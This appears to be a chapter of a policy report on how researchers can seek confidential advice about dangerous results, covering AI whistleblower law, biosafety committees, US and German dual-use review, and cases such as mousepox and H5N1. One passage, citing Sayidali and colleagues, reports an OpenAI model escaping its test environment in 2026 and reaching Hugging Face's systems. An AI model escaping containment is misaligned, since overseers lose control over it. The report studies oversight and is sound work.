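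One reader asked Stein-Perlman for evidence that he was unusually trustworthy with confidences, since people would risk a lot by talking to him. He replied that he had none he could make clear to a stranger. Another reader vouched for his character but thought he had little experience with confidential information. Stein-Perlman pointed out that employees could discuss his views on company safety with much less risk. He added that potential whistleblowers could get good advice without trusting him, because other people were publicly known to be willing to talk to them. He also said that he should ideally set up a real system for anonymous messages. He committed to at least a month and did not know whether he would continue.

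His answer was honest, but it wouldn't help an engineer who had never met him. She would have to rely on other people's opinion of his discretion. His speciality was also company policy, so he would probably have had to ask someone else about viruses.

A developer can consult a lawyer, who has a professional duty of confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege also generally prevents a court from forcing either of them to reveal what the developer said when seeking legal advice. According to Kodama and Chen, many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations, and both the US House of Representatives and AIWI maintain lists of organisations that can help. A lawyer could read the developer's contract, tell her which colleagues and officials she may approach, and help her document the matter safely. The lawyer would rarely need to know her method to do this, and would be no better than she is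 at judging how dangerous it is.

AIWI tries to join the two kinds of help. If someone is still worried after using Third Opinion, AIWI offers to introduce them to support organisations that can receive confidential information under legal privilege, and to help them find money for legal costs. Where the law permits, it then introduces the same Third Opinion experts to those organisations. This may be the option that comes closest to letting an independent expert learn more than the abstract question. But it is intended for whistleblowers, and it is unclear how much it would help someone who alleges no wrongdoing.

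AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern internally, citing the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act in the company's interest. This advice is sensible for someone about to accuse a senior manager, but it seems excessive for an engineer who wants a colleague on the safety team to look at a surprising test score, unless she already has reason to expect trouble.

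### Which conversations the law protects

American law protects employees who discuss a danger only through separate rules, each covering certain listeners and certain subjects. Congress could fill part of the gap by passing the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025. It was still a bill in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed its prospects. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

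| Rule | Status | Whom an employee may tell | What the employee must believe or suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret exception | In force since 2016 | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | That someone has broken the law |
| California law, on violations | In force; has covered breaches of SB 53 since January 2026 | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | That the employer has broken a law or regulation |
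| SB 53, on dangers (risk staff only) | In force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a member of the risk staff who can investigate or correct the problem | That the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | A supervisor or a public body | That the employer has broken the law, or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
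| EU Whistleblowing Directive, for the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer's own channel or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances | That someone has breached EU law, or is likely to |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, as of August 2026 | Government officials, or people inside the company | That someone has broken the law, or that the company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

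The trade-secret exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law, but only if they disclose the secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The engineer doesn't suspect a violation, so she shouldn't assume that the exception allows her to hand over the code. She can still ask a lawyer about her own legal position.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which staff it protects, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* on the AI news site Transformer. SB 53 gives the people it covers fairly strong protection, because a company may not use a contract or an internal rule to prevent a protected disclosure. OpenAI's policy doesn't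 limit its anonymous line to risk staff, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company may regard all its employees as covered, though a court might disagree.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, doesn't protect anyone until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The state's older whistleblower law is more useful to a New York employee with a lawful but dangerous result. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York's is the exception. To be protected under it, an employee doesn't have to work on risk or foresee 50 casualties, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

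Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can report confidentially through an online tool that the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, launched in November 2025. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also agreed not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, provided the workers have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This goes further than the legal protection because the worker doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. The engineer may still not be covered, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and her experimental model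 may be one of them.

The American bill would offer less help than its supporters' summaries suggest to an engineer who has told nobody about her fears. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that it would protect reports of lawbreaking, security weaknesses, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. She cannot report a failure to respond if she has not yet told her company about the danger. Bullock and Arnold also expect that the bill would not protect fears about highly speculative harms, or disclosures to journalists and watchdog groups.

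It would matter more to someone whose warning had been ignored. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

### Telling an outside scientist

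Suppose the engineer shows a university virologist the model's test answers over coffee. The rules in the table don't cover that conversation, because the virologist isn't an official, a lawyer or a colleague. They don't apply even if the danger is real and the engineer acted in good faith. A confidentiality agreement with the virologist wouldn't help either, because the engineer has no authority to share her employer's secrets on any terms.

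The engineer's employer could dismiss her and sue her for breach of contract, and perhaps for disclosing a trade secret. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce a very broad confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower. But the engineer isn't clearly a whistleblower, and the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would lose.

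Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises cover criticism of the company but don't release anyone from a duty to protect technical secrets.

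Export rules may also restrict the conversation. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. The controls cover some technical information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, so the model's answers could be a bigger legal problem than the training method. Published information is generally exempt. A lawyer would have to compare both the answers and the method with the current control list. Even if the engineer has a right to report a danger to an agency, that right may not allow her to send the same details to a scientist abroad.

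A company employee has almost no legal protection if she discusses a lawful but dangerous result in detail with an outside scientist. She has more freedom if she discusses only published work. For example, a virologist could tell her which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at, and whether a well-known test measures those steps, without learning that she has a model.

The answers could also improve her legal position. An employee who reports a danger generally needs reasonable grounds for believing in it to be protected, and one engineer's alarm at a test score may not be enough. If two independent experts had said, in general terms, that such a score would be a serious warning, she would have a better basis for going to her company's risk staff or an official. If they had said that the test was easy to pass by memorising textbooks, she might not need to report it. Under the American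 laws, an agency that receives her report has no duty to share its assessment of the danger, so she could make a protected disclosure and still not know whether to continue her work.

### Academics and independent developers

A university researcher with the same method is in a much easier position, because she usually has no employer's trade secret to protect and can show her results to a colleague in the virology department right away. The exceptions are research that a company paid for, work that uses a company's unreleased models, and anything covered by an agreement she has signed. SB 53 would not protect her, because it applies to employees of companies that have trained or begun training very large models. But an academic who works with such a company may be able to use its internal channel. AIWI noted that Anthropic's first published reporting policy, though written for employees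 and board members, also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test its models.

University research is largely exempt from export controls while the researchers are free to publish it. An academic who agrees to restrict publication, perhaps because a funder or adviser insists, could lose the exemption. The university's export-control office, if it has one, can advise in confidence on whether the exemption still applies, although it can't say whether the method is dangerous.

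Independent developers are the freest to discuss their work but have the fewest people to consult. Someone who trains models at home with her own money can show the code to anyone, subject to export rules and the terms of any tools she used. She has little use for whistleblower law because she has no employer who could dismiss her. But she also has no safety team or compliance officer, and Third Opinion's checklist is written for people in an organisation.

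A developer who fears her research is dangerous could write to an AI company. Anthropic accepts reports from users of its services about safety problems and ways around its models' safeguards, and says it keeps informal channels open to outside researchers. This suits a flaw in one of Anthropic's own models, which the company can fix. But if she has a general training method for making models more capable, she would be giving it to a company that could profit from it. If her worry is about viruses, she would probably do better to contact a biosecurity specialist privately, as forum users recommended in 2022. For advice on the training method, she would have to find a machine-learning expert herself and judge whether that person was discreet. Several people have proposed a national coordinator, which would at least give her someone to write to.

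## How do biosafety committees advise researchers?

A biologist with a worrying experiment usually has a biosafety committee at her institution. In the United States this committee mainly grants or refuses permission, and the institution must publish the committee's minutes, so anyone who wants private advice has to get it before she files anything. Germany has added committees whose main job is to advise, but researchers seldom consult them.

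### From a phone call to the NIH Guidelines

The American system grew out of an informal consultation. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted other colleagues, could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

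By 1974, so many laboratories could splice together DNA from different species (recombinant DNA) that phone calls could not reach everyone who might try a risky experiment. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the pause, but laboratories seem to have respected it. The pause dealt with the unilateralist's curse much as Bostrom and colleagues later recommended, because researchers waited until the group had talked.

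In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause on most recombinant DNA experiments and to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each. They could speak openly with little risk because they were worried more about accidents than misuse, and describing an accident doesn't help anyone cause it. An AI engineer with a dangerous training method could not discuss it as freely, because the description could help someone misuse it.

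The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principle into the NIH Guidelines in 1976. The Guidelines still apply, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement.

### What a biosafety committee asks

Any institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. An institution that works with the more dangerous organisms must also appoint a biosafety officer, who sits on the committee. The members must know about genetic engineering and laboratory safety, but the NIH Guidelines don't require any member to know about deliberate misuse.

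A researcher registers her experiment by describing the DNA, the organism she will put it in, any protein it should produce, and the containment she proposes. The committee can approve the work, require stricter containment or more training, or refuse. A few experiments also need NIH's approval. These include work with genes for toxins that kill at minute doses, according to a summary from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026). Another example is giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, which Berg's letter singled out in 1974. Researchers can start some low-risk experiments as soon as they register them. But William & Mary, a university in Virginia, warns its staff that starting without a required approval is a violation the institution must report to NIH.

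Universities give different advice to researchers who aren't sure which rules apply. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells them to register the work. The *Guide to NIH Guidelines* from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs refers questions about particular experiments to the biosafety officer.

Talking to that officer is the closest thing this system has to a consultation channel. The researcher doesn't need to fill out a form, and the officer can understand the experiment. But officers must report significant problems and violations to the committee, so a researcher can ask fairly safely about work she is planning, but not about work she has already begun without approval.

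Once she registers, part of the matter becomes public. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page tells institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting since June 1, 2025, and warns that NIH may release incident reports in full. People who live near a laboratory have good reason to want this disclosure. But if the minutes reveal that someone has asked about a particular way to make a virus more dangerous, they may create an attention hazard.

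The draft policy of August 2026 would make more of the system public by requiring institutions to post every incident report, including minor ones, and the committee's current membership (NIH, 2026). The policy would cover natural pathogens as well as engineered organisms. It would also let one member approve some low-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the present rules forbid. Public comment closed on October 19, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

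None of this would help the engineer much. She has no organism to register, and her company may receive no NIH money. Even if a committee agreed to review her method, its members would be accustomed to judging whether an organism could escape from a laboratory, not how quickly a method could spread or what someone might do with it.

### Reviewing research for misuse

In 2012, after experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government added a separate review for "dual-use research of concern", meaning biological research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Funding agencies had to check their own projects for it. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment.

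Under a 2014 policy, a researcher who worked with a listed agent had to notify a review entity at her institution and say whether she thought any of the seven results was likely. If the entity decided the work was of concern, the institution had to tell the funder within 30 days and send a draft risk-mitigation plan within 90. The plan might change the experiment, tighten security, or set out how to publish the results responsibly. The researcher could usually continue if she followed the plan.

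The list made clear when a researcher had to ask, but it contained no coronavirus. The government dealt with part of that gap separately. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the Obama administration in 2014 paused gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, on influenza, SARS and MERS. A 2017 framework let funding resume if a health department panel vetted the riskiest experiments. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the two systems into one policy with a longer list of agents, and gave institutions a year to prepare.

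On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the policy, note how quickly the government dropped it. The order also affected research already under way. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in general, ended it for some foreign projects, and told grant holders to review their own work.

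The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that NIH paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It has no list of agents and keeps the seven kinds of result almost unchanged. But it now bars federal funding for research that seeks any of these results, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. Those consequences can include an information hazard. A researcher who flags one of these results may now lose the project, whereas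 under the 2014 policy she could expect a plan for doing the work more safely.

There is also a category of "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund after review. It covers work that experts would expect to produce one of the seven results with a "non-trivial likelihood". The procedure is as follows:

1. Before applying for federal money, the researcher decides whether her work falls into either category and attests to her answer in writing.
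2. If it may, she and her institution's review entity, which has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, analyse the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a risk-mitigation plan. The plan has to show how she will change the experiment so that no prohibited research takes place.
4. A single national review body, made up of officials and subject experts, recommends a decision to the agency, normally within 90 days.
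5. If the funded work later appears to meet the definition of prohibited research, she must stop immediately and notify her institution and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no problem. These penalties give her a strong reason to seek advice, but also a reason to be careful whom she asks, because a colleague who knew of her doubts could later testify that she had recognised the danger.

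The policy is in force in December 2026, although much of the system is new. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the national body and until November 17 to issue guidance, but it is unclear whether they met these deadlines. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their review entities. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the national body exist.

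*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. The new policy can cover coronaviruses, which the list left out, but researchers can no longer look up a virus to see whether the rules apply. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. According to Huxiu, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. That is a harsh reading of the government's motives, but vague rules with heavy penalties could have this effect whatever the government intended.

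### Germany's advisory committees

Germany's system relies more on advice. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked research institutions to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs). Work in any field, from virology to AI training methods, counts as security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone might misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence.

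The presidents of Leopoldina and DFG say the committees' core task is to assess and advise on the potential for misuse of particular results and methods. The researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. Under the two organisations' model statutes, which institutions can adapt, an institution's members "should seek advice" before starting a project with significant risks. A university researcher in the engineer's position could ask a KEF about her method even if she had no grant application to file and no organism to register.

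Few people consult the committees. At least 122 KEFs or similar bodies advise more than 300 institutions, according to the fifth progress report on the system, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024). Surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 16 a year nationwide. That is roughly one case per committee in eight years, although some committees are newer than that. Committees advised against the project altogether in nine cases (7%). These headline totals don't separate out AI cases or opinions that asked for changes, so the committees may have improved many of the other 115 projects.

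Some committees are permanent, and others meet only when a case arises. Three infection-research institutes share a committee, and the German Society for Virology has its own for dual-use research. Goethe University Frankfurt had none in August 2024. The Weierstrass Institute, which does applied mathematics, has one, but the entry for the German Informatics Society, last updated in 2022, listed no committee. An AI researcher might therefore find a committee willing to hear her but struggle to find one that could judge a training method.

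A national joint committee of the DFG and the Leopoldina supports the local committees. It normally has 12 researchers from different fields, who in October 2024 included a virologist and a specialist in the theory of machine learning. It usually meets twice a year and leaves individual cases to the institutions. If a case is too difficult for a local committee, the Leopoldina can appoint a temporary group of experts to assess it. Such a group may be the most useful part of the system for a rare and highly technical AI result. The Leopoldina reports that the joint committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

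The local committees also discuss foreign partnerships, export controls, data protection and military funders, and the two presidents warn against overloading them. In a submission to the Bundestag, the German parliament, in October 2025, an expert proposed separate local commissions for research security, modelled on the KEFs. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also found that many committees are not firmly established in their institutions, and that expertise is often lost after a case.

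German researchers can't always treat the advice as optional. The DFG asks applicants whose projects carry a direct risk of serious misuse to explain the balance of risk and benefit, and to attach a KEF's opinion if their university's rules require them to consult one first. In some calls for proposals on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, the federal research ministry has even required applicants to involve their institution's KEF if it has one. KEFs may therefore influence funding decisions, although they can't forbid research. The university laws of four states also require research ethics committees.

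### One proposal in two countries

Suppose an AI model suggests a change that might let an animal virus infect human cells, and a university virologist wants to build the altered virus to test the suggestion. In the United States, the July policy generally doesn't cover purely computational work, so the team that ran the model has no duty under it to flag the suggestion. The virologist does have to flag it, because the policy covers plans to create or modify an organism even when the idea came from a computer.

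A researcher could start by phoning her institution's biosafety officer, who can tell her what containment and paperwork the experiment would need. For questions about misuse, the institution must appoint an official contact for dangerous gain-of-function research, who helps staff apply the policy. But this official also certifies grant applications "under penalty of law" and deals with the funding agency. The official might keep a hypothetical question confidential, but the policy doesn't guarantee it.

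If she then takes the plan to the review entity, the process is formal because the entity has to send its findings to the agency. Changing the range of hosts a virus can infect is one of the seven results. If the consequences could be serious, she can't use federal money for an experiment that seeks this result, whatever precautions she offers. She might instead propose to test only the altered protein, attached to a harmless virus that can't multiply. The review entity could help her redesign the experiment this way, and the national body might then have to review the new design. She would also have to register the work with the biosafety committee.

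Private funding wouldn't keep the plan confidential either, because an institution that receives federal life-science funds must report its privately funded research in both categories to its main federal funder every year.

In Germany she could begin with the contact person for security-relevant research, whose name is on a public list. The KEF would then weigh the possible misuse against the benefits and might advise her to go ahead, change the experiment or drop it. She would make the decision herself, unless her university or funder had attached conditions to the opinion. She would still need any permission German genetic-engineering law required for building the virus, because the KEF's advice does not replace it.

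| Whom the virologist asks | What she can get | What asking starts |
|---|---|---|
| US biosafety officer | Informal advice on containment and rules | Usually nothing, if the work hasn't begun |
| US biosafety committee | Approval, conditions or a refusal | A formal review with public minutes |
| US contact for gain-of-function research | Help with the July 2026 policy | Perhaps nothing, but the contact also deals with the funder |
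| US institutional review entity | A joint analysis of risks and benefits | A formal process that informs the funder |
| German contact person | Informal advice on whether to consult the KEF | Usually nothing |
| German KEF | An opinion on possible misuse | An advisory review, which a funder may ask to see |

The privacy of the KEF's review depends partly on her institution's statutes, so she should read them before sending details. In both countries, she can ask most freely while the experiment is still only an idea. She is in a harder position once she has a dangerous result. In the United States, a federally funded biologist who discovers that her work may have crossed the line must report it within a day, which leaves no time for a private second opinion that takes several weeks.

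### Do researchers go to committees that can't refuse?

The KEFs have no power to refuse research, yet they receive far fewer requests than the purely advisory ethics services that Taylor and colleagues surveyed, about a third of which handled ten or more requests in a year. This suggests that removing the threat of refusal isn't enough to bring researchers in, though the comparison is rough because ethics services answer many everyday questions about patients and consent.

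Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert offer two explanations: research of real concern is still rare at German institutions, and many of the committees are not visible or accepted enough. The case numbers can't show which matters more. Sixteen cases a year could mean that most worrying projects reach a committee, or that most researchers have never heard of their KEF.

American biosafety committees review far more work, but that is weak evidence of trust because researchers have to submit it. Compulsory review has a clear advantage against the unilateralist's curse because it also reaches researchers who aren't worried, whom an advisory committee may never meet. The American dual-use rules only partly solve this problem because they depend on the researcher to recognise the danger first, though an agency or an audit may catch what she misses.

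Researchers have more reason to be guarded with a committee that can block their work. The flagged NIH projects had been waiting for more than a year when the July policy appeared, and a scientist who watched a colleague's tuberculosis study stop might well describe her own work more cautiously. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens, since people who decide not to ask leave no record. The nine German rejections at least show that a committee without a veto will sometimes tell a researcher to stop. Knowing whether those nine researchers did stop would give better evidence of how much such advice influences researchers.

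## Which dangerous experiments did biology's reviews miss or catch late?

Biology's reviewers have usually checked that a risky experiment would stay contained in the laboratory, but considered misuse only after the work was finished. This happened with experiments on mousepox, bird flu and horsepox. Boston University and its federal funder disagreed about whether the funder should have been told about the plan for the university's coronavirus study. Most of these researchers knew their work was sensitive, but nobody was responsible for advising them early about how to handle it.

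### Mousepox

Ron Jackson, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and Ian Ramshaw, of the Australian National University, were trying to control mouse populations with a contraceptive vaccine carried by an altered mousepox virus. The mice in the study normally get only a mild illness from mousepox, but the altered virus killed them all. Vaccination failed to protect many mice from it. Mousepox doesn't affect people, but it is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way.

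CSIRO's biosafety committee and the Australian government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee had both reviewed the plan in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had pointed out that they might create a virus lethal to the mice, but thought it unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. Jackson recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment.

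Once they had the result, the researchers arranged their own consultation. They asked Australian colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. Nowak reported in *Killer virus* that they also consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper. The head of CSIRO contacted the government, which found no breach of the treaty against biological weapons and did not object. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001.

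The researchers chose good advisers, but the government's answer was narrow, because a treaty check can establish whether research is legal but not whether describing it is wise. Henderson himself told Nowak that open journals regularly published what amounted to blueprints for more harmful microbes, and that he had no idea how to deal with this.

Jackson said the team published to warn people that such an organism was not too difficult to create. He also pointed to four earlier papers on related viruses, so withholding this one might have protected little. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that experts remained divided. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Others credited the team's paper with prompting the development of smallpox drugs, since it showed that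 a vaccine alone might not be enough.

CSIRO stopped giving interviews and later ended the project early. The Federation of American Scientists reports that security worries had completely overshadowed the project's original purpose. A researcher deciding whether to raise a similar concern might notice that these two consulted widely and still lost the project.

### Bird flu

In 2006 NIH asked a panel of experts which questions about bird flu most needed research. The H5N1 strain rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and one priority was to learn how it might begin to spread between people. NIH then funded several projects, including ones led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The virologist Robert Webster, who served on the panel, said it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns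 "didn't really surface". The people who approved the protocols understood that the work matched national and international research priorities, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

The concern became public in September 2011, when Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The specialists in the audience now knew that this could be done, and that knowledge was itself a hazard. On October 12, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, received Fouchier's and Kawaoka's manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review.

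Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the whole board joined in, exchanging hundreds of emails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls over five and a half weeks. On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

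The board met again on March 29 and 30, after the two scientists had revised their papers and presented new data. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain, and that the paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data.

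The reversal is weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board's options had changed. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would prevent the government from quickly setting up a system to share the details selectively. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none, though several members still thought controlled access would have been best. The government accepted the new advice on April 20, as The Scientist reported.

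Some members also disliked how the second review was run. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data that nobody had peer reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained that the presentations were one-sided. NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and given grants to some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, said he had thought about the risk of offending a funder but had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH paid for much of this research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

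In 2007, the board had recommended a system for spotting such work early. The proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government issued its policy on dual-use research on the first day of the March meeting. Epstein (2025) concludes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this policy would have caught the bird flu experiments if it had been in force when they were first proposed.

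Federal reviewers later approved new H5N1 projects in the same two laboratories. After critics objected to the secrecy, officials publicised the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

### Horsepox

On January 19, 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and Ryan Noyce, of the University of Alberta in Canada, who had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. An American drug company paid for the work, which was meant to lead to a better smallpox vaccine.

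Evans told a World Health Organization committee on smallpox research about the result in 2016, more than a year before publication. But the virus already existed by then, and the committee had no authority over whether he published. The journal's dual-use committee reviewed the paper and cleared it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological weapons, wrote in *Risky Business* that no clear or routine process had considered the risks before publication.

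The strongest criticism was that Evans may not have needed to make the virus. He had said there was no other way to get horsepox, but NPR (2018) found that he could have worked with a specimen collected from the wild and had not pursued it. Koblentz (2018), a biodefence specialist, argued that the project rested on weak science and an even weaker business case, so its supposed benefits did not outweigh the risks. Replying to critics, Evans and Noyce accepted that the work was dual-use research of concern, because their approach could also recreate smallpox. They argued that the work showed the agencies guarding against smallpox what was now possible.

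Since 2013, US health officials had been able to fund certain bird flu experiments only if no less risky method could answer the same question. That rule did not cover a privately funded horsepox project in Canada. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* uses the horsepox case to argue that oversight shouldn't depend on who funds the research, since government now provides less than half of life science funding.

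### Boston University

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the Covid virus caused milder disease. They had combined Omicron's spike protein with the original virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice in a type that is very sensitive to Covid, compared with 100% for the original virus and none for Omicron. A British newspaper reported a new deadly strain, and the story spread within hours.

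The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. But Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute that funded related research in the laboratory, said the team should have discussed it with her agency first. She told reporters that the agency could then have sent the plan to a federal committee on potential pandemic pathogens, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*. The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, replied that the university had paid for the study itself and so didn't need to clear it with the agency. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* quotes him calling the rules "a murky world".

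The team had made its own case harder by crediting five NIH grants in the paper. After NIH asked about them, Boston University said that two had paid for shared equipment and that the scientists had cited the other three by mistake (*BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*). By then the argument was about grant acknowledgments and had little to do with whether the experiment was safe.

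It is unclear whether the team broke a rule. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that officials didn't generally apply the federal guidance to experiments that scientists thought of after receiving funding. They also found similar work that NIH had not publicly criticised. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had given mice coronaviruses with an Omicron spike. The agency said its study fell outside the rules because its aim was to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, replied that a study should be judged by the result it could be expected to produce.

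Syra Madad, a member of NSABB, thought the Boston proposal met the criteria for federal review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider the experiment particularly high risk, because the virus circulating among people had already evolved far beyond the variants it used. Several scientists thought a federal review would have approved it. An early phone call would probably have delayed the university by a few weeks but prevented a public quarrel. No rule clearly required one.

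### How much committees and journals catch

Nobody knows how many similar experiments go unnoticed, because review is inconsistent and reviewers publish little. Gillum and Vogel (2022) write that the United States has no standard definition of a biosafety officer or standard procedure for reviews inside institutions. The jobs are often badly paid, and turnover is high. Universities can't pay biosafety staff from federal research grants. They add that an officer with a difficult dual-use case has no public network of colleagues to consult, and has to find institutions that do similar work and hope they will share their experience. The officers who are supposed to give researchers informal advice could therefore benefit from a consultation channel themselves.

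In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of American biosafety committees for their minutes. Many did not produce usable records, and some had rarely or never met. These findings are more than 20 years old, and the group was hostile to much of this research, but its hostility does not easily explain the missing minutes.

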